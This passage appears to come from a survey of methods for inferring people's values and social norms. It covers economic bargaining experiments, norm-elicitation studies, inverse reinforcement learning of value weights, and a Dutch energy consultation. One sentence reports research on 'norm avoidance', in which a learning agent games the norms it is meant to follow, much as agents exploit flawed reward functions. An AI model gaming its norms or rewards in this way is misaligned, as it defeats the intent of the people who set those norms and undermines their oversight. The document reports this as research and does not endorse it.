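A more direct test is to remove the responder's power to refuse, which turns the ultimatum game into the dictator game. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) had people play one of the two games, with and without real money. When they paid the players, the outcomes of the two games differed significantly, and doubling the sum didn't change this. They concluded that fairness alone cannot explain the behaviour.

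But it does seem to explain some of it. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that 79% of the dictators in the $10 version left the other player something and 20% left half. The most common gift was $3.

*Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis, pools 96 observations of the ultimatum game and 144 of the dictator game. The average offer was 42.6% of the money in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, and 30.6% in the dictator game, where they can't. The paper calls the part of an offer that proposers add to avoid refusal a "strategic gift".

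With a pie of 1,000, these offers correspond to demands of 574 and 694. Under the 2020 formula for values, a demand of 574 gives a *di* of 0.23, which means wealth matters about 1.3 times as much as fairness. A demand of 694 gives a *di* of 0.79, which means wealth matters 2.3 times as much. A program with data only from the ultimatum game would therefore considerably overestimate how much the average proposer cares about fairness. Premise 1 fails here because the model leaves out a cause that accounts for more than a quarter of the average offer.

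The program couldn't correct this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap between the games varies with economic development. According to the meta-analysis, the gap is about 6 percentage points in the least developed countries, which is not statistically significant, and nearly 18 points in the most developed ones. Where the experiments took place may explain part of this difference, since laboratories are more common in richer countries. But dictators still gave less in more developed countries after the researchers controlled for this.

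Comparing the dictator and ultimatum games can also show why behaviour changes. Harbaugh, Krause and Liday (2003), in *Bargaining by Children*, had children aged seven to 18 play both, and their bargaining changed substantially with age. The ultimatum game alone could not have separated changes in their preferences for fairness from changes in their bargaining skill. With both games, most of the change seemed to come from their preferences for fairness.

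A dictator's gift is hard to interpret, though. In 1995, Bolton and Zwick tested a variant called the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses only his own share. Proposers chose between an even split of $4 and an uneven one that gave them between $2.20 and $3.80. In the last five of ten rounds, every proposer took the larger share and every responder accepted. When a refusal cost both players their money, only 30% of games ended this way. The results suggest that proposers in the ultimatum game fear punishment, but they make it unclear why dictators give anything.

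Bolton and colleagues ran a new experiment and concluded that dictators decide how much to give from the money available in the whole session, not in each game. The impunity players had ten games, while the dictators in the earlier studies had one. This makes it harder for a profiling agent to learn about one person from many rounds. A woman who would give away 300 in a single game might give 300 in the first of twenty games and nothing afterwards, and a program that treated each round as a separate decision would infer that she had stopped caring.

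Hoffman and colleagues suspected that dictators give because they worry about what the experimenter thinks of them. They had each dictator open an envelope in private, keep as many of the ten one-dollar bills inside as they liked, and replace each bill they kept with a slip of blank paper. A few envelopes contained only paper, so nobody could tell whether a recipient who got nothing had been paired with a selfish dictator. Two thirds of the 36 dictators kept everything and only two gave half.

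Later evidence is less clear. Bolton and colleagues found no effect of being observed by the experimenter, and attribute the differences between studies to how the written instructions described the game. The meta-analysis also found no significant effect of anonymity from the experimenter.

The description of the situation can matter. Hoffman and colleagues describe two experiments by Hoffman and Spitzer in which pairs bargained over $14. If they failed to agree, one of them, the "controller", would get $12 and the other nothing. When chance determined the controller, all 12 pairs split the money evenly, although every controller could have had $5 more by refusing to agree. When the controllers had won their position in a contest and the instructions said they had earned it, only four of 22 pairs split evenly. Winning the contest seems more likely to have changed what people thought was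 appropriate, which is a matter of norms, than to have made them value equality less.

### Measuring the norm apart from the choice

To find out whether a norm caused a choice, researchers need evidence of the norm other than the choice itself. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) described the options in a dictator game to 199 people and asked them to rate how socially appropriate each one was, on a four-point scale from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". Respondents earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen option matched the most common answer in their session. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say rather than their own opinion.

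Each respondent rated one of two games. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and may give some of it away. In the "bully" game, both players start with $5 and the dictator may give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same final divisions, but respondents judged taking money more harshly than failing to give it. The ratings below run from −1 to 1.

| Final division (dictator, other player) | Standard game | Bully game |
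|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Krupka and Weber then had 106 other people act as dictators in one of the two games, with real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% of dictators chose an even split in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Among those who left the other player less than half, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. The ratings had predicted both differences. Moving from an even split to $6 and $4 lowers the rating by 1.02 in the bully game but only 0.73 in the standard game, so dictators have more reason to split evenly in the bully game. Moving from $6 and $4 to keeping everything lowers it by another 0.81 in the bully game and 0.94 in the standard game, so dictators who take something in the bully game have less reason to stop at a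 dollar.

The 2020 model could not produce this result from values alone. It scores wealth and fairness by the final division, and the divisions are the same in both games. Krupka and Weber use a different utility:

u(a) = β × money + γ × N(a)

where N(a) is the appropriateness of action *a*, and β and γ are the weights on money and on following norms. Fitting this to the choices gave a β of 0.656 and a γ of 1.858. With these weights, keeping everything has a utility of 5.07 in the standard game, compared with 4.90 for an even split. In the bully game keeping everything is worth 4.89 and an even split 5.01. The same weights therefore favour different divisions. (Krupka and Weber assume noisy choices, so a higher utility only makes an option more likely.)

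The ratio 2γ/β is the amount people would pay to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. It was $5.66 in this experiment and $5.68 in data from an earlier one by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, but only $2.67 in a third data set, so the amount isn't completely stable.

In an experiment by Lazear and colleagues, dictators could leave with the whole $10, and the other player would never learn that there had been anything to share. Most took this option, and the average gift fell by about half. Krupka and Weber's respondents rated the social appropriateness of leaving at −0.07, but that of staying and keeping everything at −0.82. Someone who wants the other person to have money would stay and give it, so a person who gives when she has to play but leaves when she can is probably giving to follow a norm.

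But γ doesn't measure norm-following alone. An even split gets the highest rating in both games, so a dictator who valued equality and ignored norms would look as if she cared a lot about appropriateness. The evidence for the influence of norms comes from the difference between the games, which were played by two different groups of people. To make the same comparison for one person, a program would need her choices in both games.

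It would also have to know whose norms she has in mind. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) asked people born in the United States and elsewhere about tipping and punctuality, and varied whose ratings they had to match. The rater's own position seems to matter less. *Identifying social norms using coordination games: spectators vs. stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties gave similar ratings. This is reassuring, because one might expect dictators to rate selfishness leniently.

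Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured how strongly each person is inclined to follow rules. Participants guided a figure past a series of red traffic lights. The instructions told them to wait for green, but waiting cost them money and nobody punished them for walking on. The time a person waits measures her rule-following without relying on how she divides money. The researchers then related this measure to behaviour in games including the dictator and ultimatum games. A profiling agent could use such a task as separate evidence about *vw*, the weight a person gives her own values relative to norms. It would have to assume that someone who obeys an experimenter's explicit rule also follows the unspoken norms of bargaining, which may not be true of everyone.

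### Following a norm only if others do

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people follow social norms conditionally. A person prefers to comply if she expects enough others to comply (an empirical expectation) and believes enough others think she should (a normative expectation). If she lacks either expectation, she may ignore the norm even though she knows it. A personal moral conviction doesn't depend on such expectations. Someone who thinks an even split is right will offer one even if she believes nobody else does.

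The simulated human agent follows norms differently, because its demand is always the same weighted average of its value demand and its norm demand. Suppose a woman's own values favour a demand of 700, but she believes that nearly all proposers ask for 500 and that responders think they should. On Bicchieri's account, she will ask for 500. If she then learns that most proposers ask for 700, she no longer has a reason to comply and will ask for 700 too. A simulated agent with the same values, a *vw* of 0.5 and a norm demand of 500 would ask for 600 in the first situation. Learning what other proposers ask for would not change its demand, because it infers the norm only from replies to its own demands.

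No constant *vw* describes this woman, because her demands fit a *vw* of 0 while she complies and a *vw* of 1 afterwards. A program might conclude that her values had become more important to her, when only her beliefs about other people had changed.

In *Do the right thing: But only if others do so*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) tested how people's choices depend on what they expect others to do and what they expect others to think is right. They gave players in a dictator game who decided how to split money information that shifted their expectations towards either fairness or selfishness. When what others did conflicted with what others thought right, the players' expectations about what others did significantly predicted their choices. Their expectations about what others thought right had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for their expectations about what others did.

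This result may be compatible with Krupka and Weber's, even though their ratings of what people should do predict behaviour well. Their dictators had no information about how others had chosen. If people normally assume that others behave appropriately, a rating of appropriateness also roughly reflects what they expect others to do. The two kinds of expectation would then differ only when someone learns that others are breaking the norm.

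Mercuur and colleagues' definition of a norm covers both what a person expects others to do and what she thinks others consider right, but their model and its 2020 successor represent these two expectations with a single number. To test Bicchieri's account, the model would need separate numbers for what a player thinks other proposers demand and what she thinks responders consider right, as well as a rule for when she stops complying.

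### Programs that infer norms

Many programs infer a group's norms rather than how much weight one person gives them. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a probabilistic method that learns both from people who mostly obey the norms and from people who mostly break them. Earlier methods learned from only one or the other.

Suppose a program is used to infer whether a norm in an unfamiliar group forbids demands above 600, based on one demand from each of ten proposers. It assumes that 5% of demands would exceed 600 if the norm existed and 30% would if it didn't. If none of the ten demands exceeds 600, the data are (0.95/0.7)¹⁰, or about 21, times as likely with the norm as without it. If one does, the ratio falls to about 2.6, so the data still favour the norm, but much less strongly.

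Its conclusion depends on the 30%. If proposers in a group without the norm rarely exceeded 600 because they feared refusal, the right figure might also be 5%. The ten demands would then be equally likely with and without the norm, so they would not be evidence for or against it.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), learning agents distinguish norms from desires by assuming that each individual pursues its own desires while most comply with a shared set of norms. A newcomer can then infer an existing population's obligations and prohibitions from cases of compliance and violation. A group whose members start with different beliefs about the norms can also converge on a shared set, which helps keep the norms stable.

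The assumption that norms are shared helps to separate a norm from an individual's values. A player who never demands more than 600 may just like moderate demands, but if a hundred players with very different tastes all keep to that limit, the cause is more likely something they share. That could be a norm, but it could also be a fear of refusal or a sincere belief in fairness. An agent that assumes everything people share is a norm would mistake either of these for one.

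Another approach represents norms as constraints that rule out certain actions completely. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2020) start with a known reward and look for actions that someone pursuing it would often take but the observed people avoid. If a program's model predicts that money-seekers will exceed 600 in 30% of their demands, adding a constraint against exceeding 600 makes ten demands below 600 about 35 times as likely ((1/0.7)¹⁰). If the model takes refusals into account and predicts that only 5% of demands will exceed 600, the constraint makes the same data just 1.7 times as likely. A program with a realistic model of selfish behaviour is therefore less likely to infer a norm that isn't there.

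Constraints suit some norms better than others. In Krupka and Weber's standard game, keeping everything was the least appropriate option, yet 16 of the 52 dictators did it. They evidently treated the norm as something that could be outweighed, not as an absolute barrier. Mercuur and colleagues suggest something in between, a norm that limits a proposer to a range of demands. Her values would determine her choice within that range and have no influence outside it, while the 2020 formula gives them the same weight everywhere.

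Norms also have exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) proposes an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons that make a norm inapplicable in a given context, and the further reasons that make it apply again. In Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments, winning the contest seems to have made the norm of splitting evenly inapplicable. A program that had only seen controllers chosen by chance would predict even splits from the winners as well.

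Alcaraz also studies "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent games the norms it is supposed to follow, much as other agents exploit flaws in their reward functions. The dictators who left quietly with $10 did something similar. Avoidance is useful evidence about people because someone who goes out of her way to escape a norm probably doesn't value what it protects.

### Observations that would separate the motives

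The three explanations for a demand of 600 predict different behaviour when the situation changes. The table compares a selfish player who fears refusal, a player whose values favour 600, and a player who follows a norm of 600.

| Change | Fears refusal | Values favour 600 | Follows a norm of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responder can no longer refuse | Demands 1,000 | Demands 600 | Demands 600, if she thinks the norm still applies |
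| Responders turn out to accept 800 | Demands about 800 | Demands 600 | Demands more, if she takes acceptance as a sign of what they expect |
| Other proposers turn out to demand 800, but responders refuse as often as before | Demands 600 | Demands 600 | Demands 800 |
| She can leave secretly with all 1,000 | Leaves | Stays | Leaves, if the norm only covers those who play |

The profiling agent of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues can observe only the second kind of change, because it learns about a player from her reactions to acceptances and refusals. From these reactions it can distinguish a player who follows her values from one who fears rejection or follows a norm. It can't easily distinguish the last two from each other, because a player learns from a refusal both what responders expect and what they will tolerate. More rounds of the same game wouldn't solve this, even if the decision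 model were otherwise correct.

The first and third changes together would separate all three. A program could ask the player what she would demand if the responder had to accept, and what she would demand if she learned that most other proposers asked for 800. The second question has to specify that responders are no more tolerant than before. Otherwise a selfish player may raise her demand because she infers that responders tend to accept demands of 800.

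A real player is likely to have several motives at once. Suppose she normally demands 600, but demands 750 when the responder can't refuse, and 800 when the responder can't refuse and others also demand more. Fear and the norm then both play some part. To estimate how much each contributes, the program would need a decision model that includes her beliefs about refusals, and it could still get that model wrong.

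The distinction matters most when a norm changes. Suppose people in a player's community come to regard 500 as the normal demand, while responders still accept 600 as often as before. If the player had been following the norm, a program acting for her should now ask for 500. If her own values favour 600, or if she is selfish and 600 still earns her the most, it should keep asking for 600. A program that had recorded the old norm as her value would keep asking for 600 even if she would no longer do so herself. If many people used such programs, their demands could sustain the old norm, because people judge what is normal partly by what they see others do.

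## Learning the weights of several values from sequences of actions

In the ultimatum game, a player makes one decision per round, and Mercuur and colleagues could write formulas for how well that decision serves wealth and fairness. Many everyday activities are harder to describe. For example, a driver crossing a city makes dozens of small decisions that affect her time and fuel use, and nobody has a standard formula for how comfortable a road is. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for activities like this.

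Their program learns the grounding of each value, which measures how far an action or outcome serves that value in a particular domain, and the weights that each person gives to the values. The method assumes that people share the groundings but have their own weights. In the 2020 model, the groundings were the formulas for wealth and fairness, so the profiling agent had to learn only the weights.

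### Two routes across town

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the idea with a driver who can take a short route through the congested city centre or a slightly slower highway. They measure efficiency by travel time and sustainability by fuel use. Both should be low, so the scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Score with weights of 2 and 1 |
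|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver weighs efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, yet she takes the highway, which is greener but slower than the other route. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability, so even at half the weight, the gain in sustainability outweighs the loss in efficiency. A program that assumed people always follow their most important value would wrongly conclude that sustainability matters more to her than efficiency.

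This one choice reveals little about her weights, because she would take the highway at any efficiency weight up to about 2.7 times the sustainability weight (0.8/0.3). To narrow the range, a program would have to observe her choosing between other routes.

The meaning of "twice as heavily" depends on the units. If the times in the table are in hours, they equal 108 and 126 minutes. With the same weights of 2 and 1, the city route would score −218 in minutes and the highway −253.2, so the city route would now score higher. To describe the same driver in minutes, the efficiency weight would have to be 1/30, and she would seem to care thirty times as much about sustainability as about efficiency. Two people's weights are therefore comparable only if the program used the same groundings and units for both.

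### Learning what a value means

To learn a grounding, the program needs comparisons of whole courses of action on one value at a time. An expert might compare the two routes for efficiency while ignoring fuel, and then for sustainability while ignoring time. Watching someone who always picks the most efficient route would not show how the other routes rank.

Each comparison is a number *y* between 0 and 1:

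y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

Here τ and τ′ are the two courses of action, and A is how well each serves the value. If *y* is 0.5, they serve it equally well, and the closer *y* is to 1, the better τ serves it compared with τ′. The formula is the same as for noisily rational choice, but here *y* measures how much better one course serves the value, not how often someone would choose it. For the city route compared with the highway, *y* is 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability.

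A neural network assigns a reward to every action in every situation. The program adds up the rewards along each sequence of actions, calculates the *y* they imply, and adjusts the network until the result matches the expert's. It trains a separate network for each value.

The program needs to know how much better one route is than another on each value, because the driver's weights trade one difference against another. Suppose the expert says only that the city route is more efficient and the highway more sustainable. The program could then learn a gap of 0.8 for efficiency and 0.3 for sustainability, when the true gaps are 0.3 and 0.8. Both rankings would be right, but with weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability, the program would send her through the city when the highway is the better route for her.

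Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if training succeeds completely and a chain of comparisons links all the courses, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by the same constant for every course, so the same route still scores highest. They also prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of *p* known features, comparisons among *p* + 1 well-chosen courses are enough in the best case. For roads with three features, that means four routes. In their experiments, however, they used 7,000 comparisons for each value on the road network and 10,000 for each in the firefighter simulation.

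Few experts could say that one route is better than another to a degree of 0.57. The paper suggests having people rate each course on a scale and putting the ratings into the formula, so that ratings of 4 and 3 would give a *y* of 0.73. This works only if people use the scales for different values in the same way. If they rated efficiency from 1 to 10 and sustainability from 1 to 5, the problem with units would return.

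### Learning a person's weights

Once the program has the groundings, it estimates a person's weights with inverse reinforcement learning:

1. Start with arbitrary weights and use them to combine the rewards for the separate values into one reward.
2. Calculate how a noisily rational agent with that reward would act in every situation.
3. Work out how often this agent would take each action in each situation.
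4. Compare these frequencies with the person's own. Raise the weight of a value if her actions serve it better than predicted, and lower it if they serve it worse.
5. Repeat until the frequencies match as closely as possible.

This procedure adjusts all the weights together, unlike the exhaustive search in the 2020 study, so it remains practical with many values. But it stops when it finds weights that reproduce the behaviour, and other weights might reproduce it equally well.

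The program can also perform either step alone. For example, if a questionnaire had already established the groundings, it could learn only the weights.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The method assumes that how well a course of action serves a value is the sum of what each step contributes. This is true of time and fuel but not always of fairness. Suppose two people divide 1,000 twice, and one of them takes 700 the first time and 300 the second. The 2020 model's fairness formula gives each division 0.6, for a total of 1.2, while two even splits would total 2. But both people end up with 1,000 either way, so someone who judges fairness over the whole relationship would consider the two outcomes equally fair. The program could account for this by including each person's running total in the situation, but it would then have many more situations to learn about.

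It also assumes that a person's overall score is a weighted sum of the values, with no negative weights. A weighted sum can't represent everyone who likes a compromise. For example, three routes might score (−1, −3), (−2.2, −2.2) and (−3, −1) on efficiency and sustainability. A driver who wants to avoid both a very slow trip and a very wasteful one may take the middle route. But with a weight of 1 on each value, that route totals −4.4 and the others −4, and unequal weights make one of the others even better by comparison. Mercuur and colleagues rejected a weighted sum for a similar reason. Ruling out negative weights also excludes people who want to work against a value, such as a driver who enjoys wasting fuel.

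A third assumption is that a rational agent guided by the listed values could reproduce the person's choices, with other considerations only breaking ties. Suppose the driver goes through the city because she has to drop her son off at school. The program has no information about the school, so it infers that she weighs efficiency at least 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesise that the results of human decisions are close enough to those of adding up values, without claiming that people reason this way. They leave testing the hypothesis to later work.

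Finally, everyone has to mean roughly the same thing by each value. The paper notes that fairness may mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. A contest winner who refused an even split in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments may have cared a great deal about fairness but taken it to mean getting what one had earned. A program that measures fairness by equal shares would infer that he cared little about it, even if he only defined it differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider agreement more likely in fields such as medicine, where professionals share an understanding of values like patient autonomy.

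This method has no counterpart to *vw*, so norms have no weight of their own. They count only through what happens to people who break them, and a norm that nobody enforces, such as letting other drivers merge, has no effect in the model. Suppose using a bus lane saves a driver 18 minutes but carries a one-in-ten chance of being stopped for an hour. The expected delay is 6 minutes, so a driver who cares only about time should use the lane. If a driver avoids it because driving there is against the rules, the program has to attribute her choice to comfort or some other listed value.

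### Simulated firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two groups of simulated agents whose weights they had set themselves. In the first test, firefighters in a burning building choose among seven actions in 1,200 possible situations. Their two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives even at great risk. Containing the fire scores 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity. Evacuating people scores 1 on proximity, but its professionalism score falls as the fire grows.

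(The printed rule for evacuation also makes it less professional when the firefighter knows the building well, although the text describes the opposite. This doesn't affect the test, since the program learns whatever rule produced the comparisons. But slips like this are a good reason for learning groundings instead of writing them by hand.)

These groundings are hard to learn because the scores depend on the circumstances. Even so, when the researchers applied the same weights to the learned and the true groundings, both ranked two random courses the same way in about 99% of cases. The program then recovered the weights to within 0.002. For an agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it found 0.401 and 0.601.

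This is impressive because firefighters with different values behave quite similarly. Over 50 actions, those who care only about professionalism average 4.89 on it, compared with 4.26 for those who care only about proximity. But the researchers gave the program the exact probability of every action, which no observer of real people has, instead of a sample of behaviour. The firefighters were also noisily rational in just the way the program assumed, so this test, like the 2020 study, could not reveal a wrong decision model.

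### Routes through Shanghai

The second test uses 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. The simulated drivers care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency, so the researchers assigned fuel, discomfort and time costs to each type of road. They scaled each cost relative to the path with the highest cost. The groundings are simple sums of these costs, and the program learned them almost exactly.

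It also reproduced every driver's routes, apart from ties between equally good ones. But it didn't always recover the weights, as the table shows for four of the ten drivers. The weights are listed in the order sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and the last column shows how often the learned weights led to the right choice between two random courses.

| True weights | Learned weights | Average scores of the driver's routes | Correct comparisons |
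|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | −6.66, −9.47, −4.72 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 | 95.0% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | −6.77, −9.06, −4.81 | 97.8% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the program gives it a weight of about 15%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain this by the correlation between values. Driving on a residential street uses more fuel and takes more time than driving the same distance on a primary road, so a driver who avoids residential streets may want to save either. The estimate can then give sustainability some of the weight that belongs to efficiency, or the reverse.

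The drivers in the second and third rows have very different weights, but their routes have the same average scores on all three values, to two decimal places. The driver in the fourth row, who ignores efficiency, has almost the same scores.

Unlike the firefighters, these drivers always take the best route. This probably adds to the problem, because they never make the second-best choices that would show how close a decision was.

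On this map, the wrong weights do no harm if the program only has to choose the best route. They would matter in a city where the fastest roads used the most fuel. When choosing a route there for the driver in the second row, the program would add up to 0.33 units of travel time to save one unit of fuel (0.148/0.447), although she wouldn't give up any time to save fuel. To correct the error, the program would have to ask her or see her choose where time and fuel conflict, because more trips on the same roads wouldn't help.

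### Swiss train travellers in three groups

Estimating separate weights for every person takes a lot of data, and people with similar backgrounds may weigh values alike. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) therefore sort people into groups and estimate one set of weights for each group. An earlier method, MORAL (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), also allowed for different value systems. It learns rewards that comply with norms through inverse reinforcement learning, and it also uses preferences between courses of action that reflect various value systems. But according to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, it doesn't model the values explicitly.

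The 2025 study used data from a Swiss survey in which 388 travellers each chose nine times between two train connections that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers did not observe the travellers' actual trips, and each choice was a single decision rather than a sequence.

The study assumes that the travellers cared about time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The travellers never compared connections on these values, so the researchers constructed the comparisons themselves. They counted a connection as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter time between trains. In the 28% of cases where neither connection was better on both, they let the program determine which was more comfortable.

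They judge a result by three measures:

- **Coherence** is the share of comparisons about single values that the learned groundings get right.
- **Representativeness** is the share of a traveller's choices that her group's weights predict, averaged over all travellers.
- **Conciseness** is how often the two most similar groups would choose differently.

The program gives priority to coherence, then tries to maximise conciseness/(1 − representativeness), which favours groups that fit their members well and differ clearly from one another. To form the groups, it assigns each traveller to the weights that best predict her choices, adjusts the weights to fit the new groups, and repeats both steps. It also makes random changes to avoid getting stuck with a poor division.

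This program learns the groundings and weights together, because its comparisons show only which connection is better. Suppose connection A scores 1 and 0 on two values, and B scores 0 and 1. We know only that C lies between them on both. A traveller ranks A first, B second and C last. If C scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 explain her ranking. If it scores 0.3 and 0.7, no weights do, because C's weighted score can't be lower than both of the others. Both groundings fit the comparisons, so a program that chose one without using her ranking might choose the wrong one. In the train data, learning the groundings first led to a representativeness of 75.0%, compared with 80.7% for learning both together with a single group.

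With three groups, representativeness rose to 84.5%:

| | Mostly comfort | Mostly time | Mostly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of travellers | 262 | 88 | 38 |
| Weights for time, cost and comfort | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 |
| Choices predicted | 86.5% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| On business trips | 6% | 23% | 3% |
| On shopping trips | 9% | 3% | 16% |

The two most similar groups would disagree on 42.9% of the choices. (The text of the paper says 46.1%, but only 42.9% fits the ratio it reports.)

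The program had no data on why people were travelling, so it is encouraging that many business travellers ended up in the group that cares about time, when only 9% of all travellers were on business trips. The excess of shoppers in the cost group is weaker evidence, because 16% of 38 people is about six. Even the result for business travellers may not reflect their values, since employers often pay for business trips and these travellers may have ignored the price for that reason.

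The researchers chose the number of groups partly by judgement. The program always used as many groups as they allowed, and its own criterion favoured two, but they preferred three because two groups predicted the choices hardly any better than one.

The large weight on comfort is also doubtful. With a single group, the program put almost all the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the program fitted the choices by using the 28% of cases where comfort had no fixed meaning. If so, "comfort" partly stands for whatever helped to explain the choices.

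A further test shows how much the weights depend on the groundings. When the researchers stopped making the program prioritise coherence, the weights for a single group changed to 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort. Representativeness rose to 89.5%, but the learned meaning of time efficiency matched only 64% of the comparisons. With three groups, the one that cared mostly about time disappeared. The travellers' choices were the same throughout, so the changes came entirely from the meanings the program learned for the values.

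A model that did not use values predicted about 96% of the choices, but these were apparently the same choices it was trained on, so some of its advantage may come from memorising them. Even so, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the travellers' preferences were too complex for a weighted sum of three simple values.

### Groups that act over many steps

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the grouping to sequences of actions. Besides groundings and weights, the program learns a policy for each group, which is a rule for acting as the group's members would want. All the people in the study are simulated, and they compare courses of action on each value separately and then overall, using their own weights.

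The program first learns from a fixed set of comparisons. While it practises acting on what it has learned, it keeps querying randomly chosen agents about the courses of action it tries. These queries help because comparisons of arbitrary behaviour may give little information about the behaviour a group would choose. An older version that learned only from the fixed comparisons produced very poor policies.

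In a smaller version of the firefighter simulation, 15 agents had five different sets of weights. The new program usually sorted them into four groups and sometimes into five, and it predicted 96.8% of their overall comparisons. An existing method that also asks questions while it learns predicted 92.2%. In the second simulation, a car has to reach its destination while keeping pedestrians safe and avoiding bumps. The 28 agents had 14 sets of weights, and the program sorted them into four to six groups. It predicted 90.8% of their comparisons, only slightly more than the existing method's 89.0%. Its grounding for comfort was right only 74.8% of the time.

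The policies served the values nearly as well as policies learned from the true rewards. In the firefighter simulation, however, only 47% of the weights learned for the groups led to policies exactly on the frontier, where serving one value better means serving another worse. Sometimes two groups had different weights and disagreed about which courses of action were better, but their policies were identical, so no one could have distinguished the groups by their actions alone.

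## Combining what people choose with the reasons they give

When actions alone don't reveal people's values, a program could ask for their reasons. For example, a woman who puts solar panels on her roof could say whether she wants to protect the climate or save money. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) estimated people's values from their choices and the reasons they wrote down. (Siebert is the Cavalcante Siebert who led the 2020 ultimatum game study.) This time the choices came from real people, who had taken part in a Dutch consultation on energy policy. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to test whom a program should question first.

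Since nobody knows real people's true values, the researchers needed another standard for judging the estimates. They simplified the task by estimating a ranking of five values for each person instead of numerical weights. The ranking does not represent norms separately.

### The Dutch energy consultation

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in an online consultation on energy policy for the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The municipality wanted to develop the policy with residents and avoid the resistance that earlier projects had met. Each participant had 100 points to divide among six options, which the organisers had worked out with 45 citizens. Participants could then write a reason for each option they had given points to, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 reasons.

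Four annotators drew the values from these texts rather than from a list made in advance, and agreed on 18. Siebert and colleagues kept five that appeared at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone clearly in charge), cooperation, and self-determination (residents deciding for themselves about renewable energy).

The researchers also needed to know which values each option serves. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the reasons participants gave for that option mentioned the value. The table shows the result.

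| Option | Average points | Values counted as relevant | Most frequently mentioned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | All five | Leadership (349 times) |
| Inhabitants do it themselves | 21.72 | All five | Self-determination (305) |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation | Cost-effectiveness (102) |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape | Nature and landscape (269) |
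| Energy storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, self-determination | Cost-effectiveness (89) |
| Becoming a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, cooperation | Cost-effectiveness (58) |

(This is the 2025 version. The 2022 version also counts cooperation as relevant to large-scale generation, although only 17 reasons mention it.)

### Why reasons might outrank choices

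When a participant's points and her reasons suggest different rankings of the values, Siebert and colleagues give priority to the reasons. They base this rule on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing.

According to Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012), a person who values something normally believes that it is valuable, is prone to various emotions about it, and feels that these emotions are justified. She is also disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when she deliberates about what to do. Siebert and colleagues base a three-step argument on this disposition, which they express by saying that valuing is "deliberatively consequential".

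1. Someone who values a thing treats considerations about it as reasons when she deliberates.
2. If her choice resulted from such deliberation, the reasons she gives for it will mention the values behind it.
3. If her reasons mention one value and her choice suggests another, the value in her reasons is therefore more likely to be the one she cares about.

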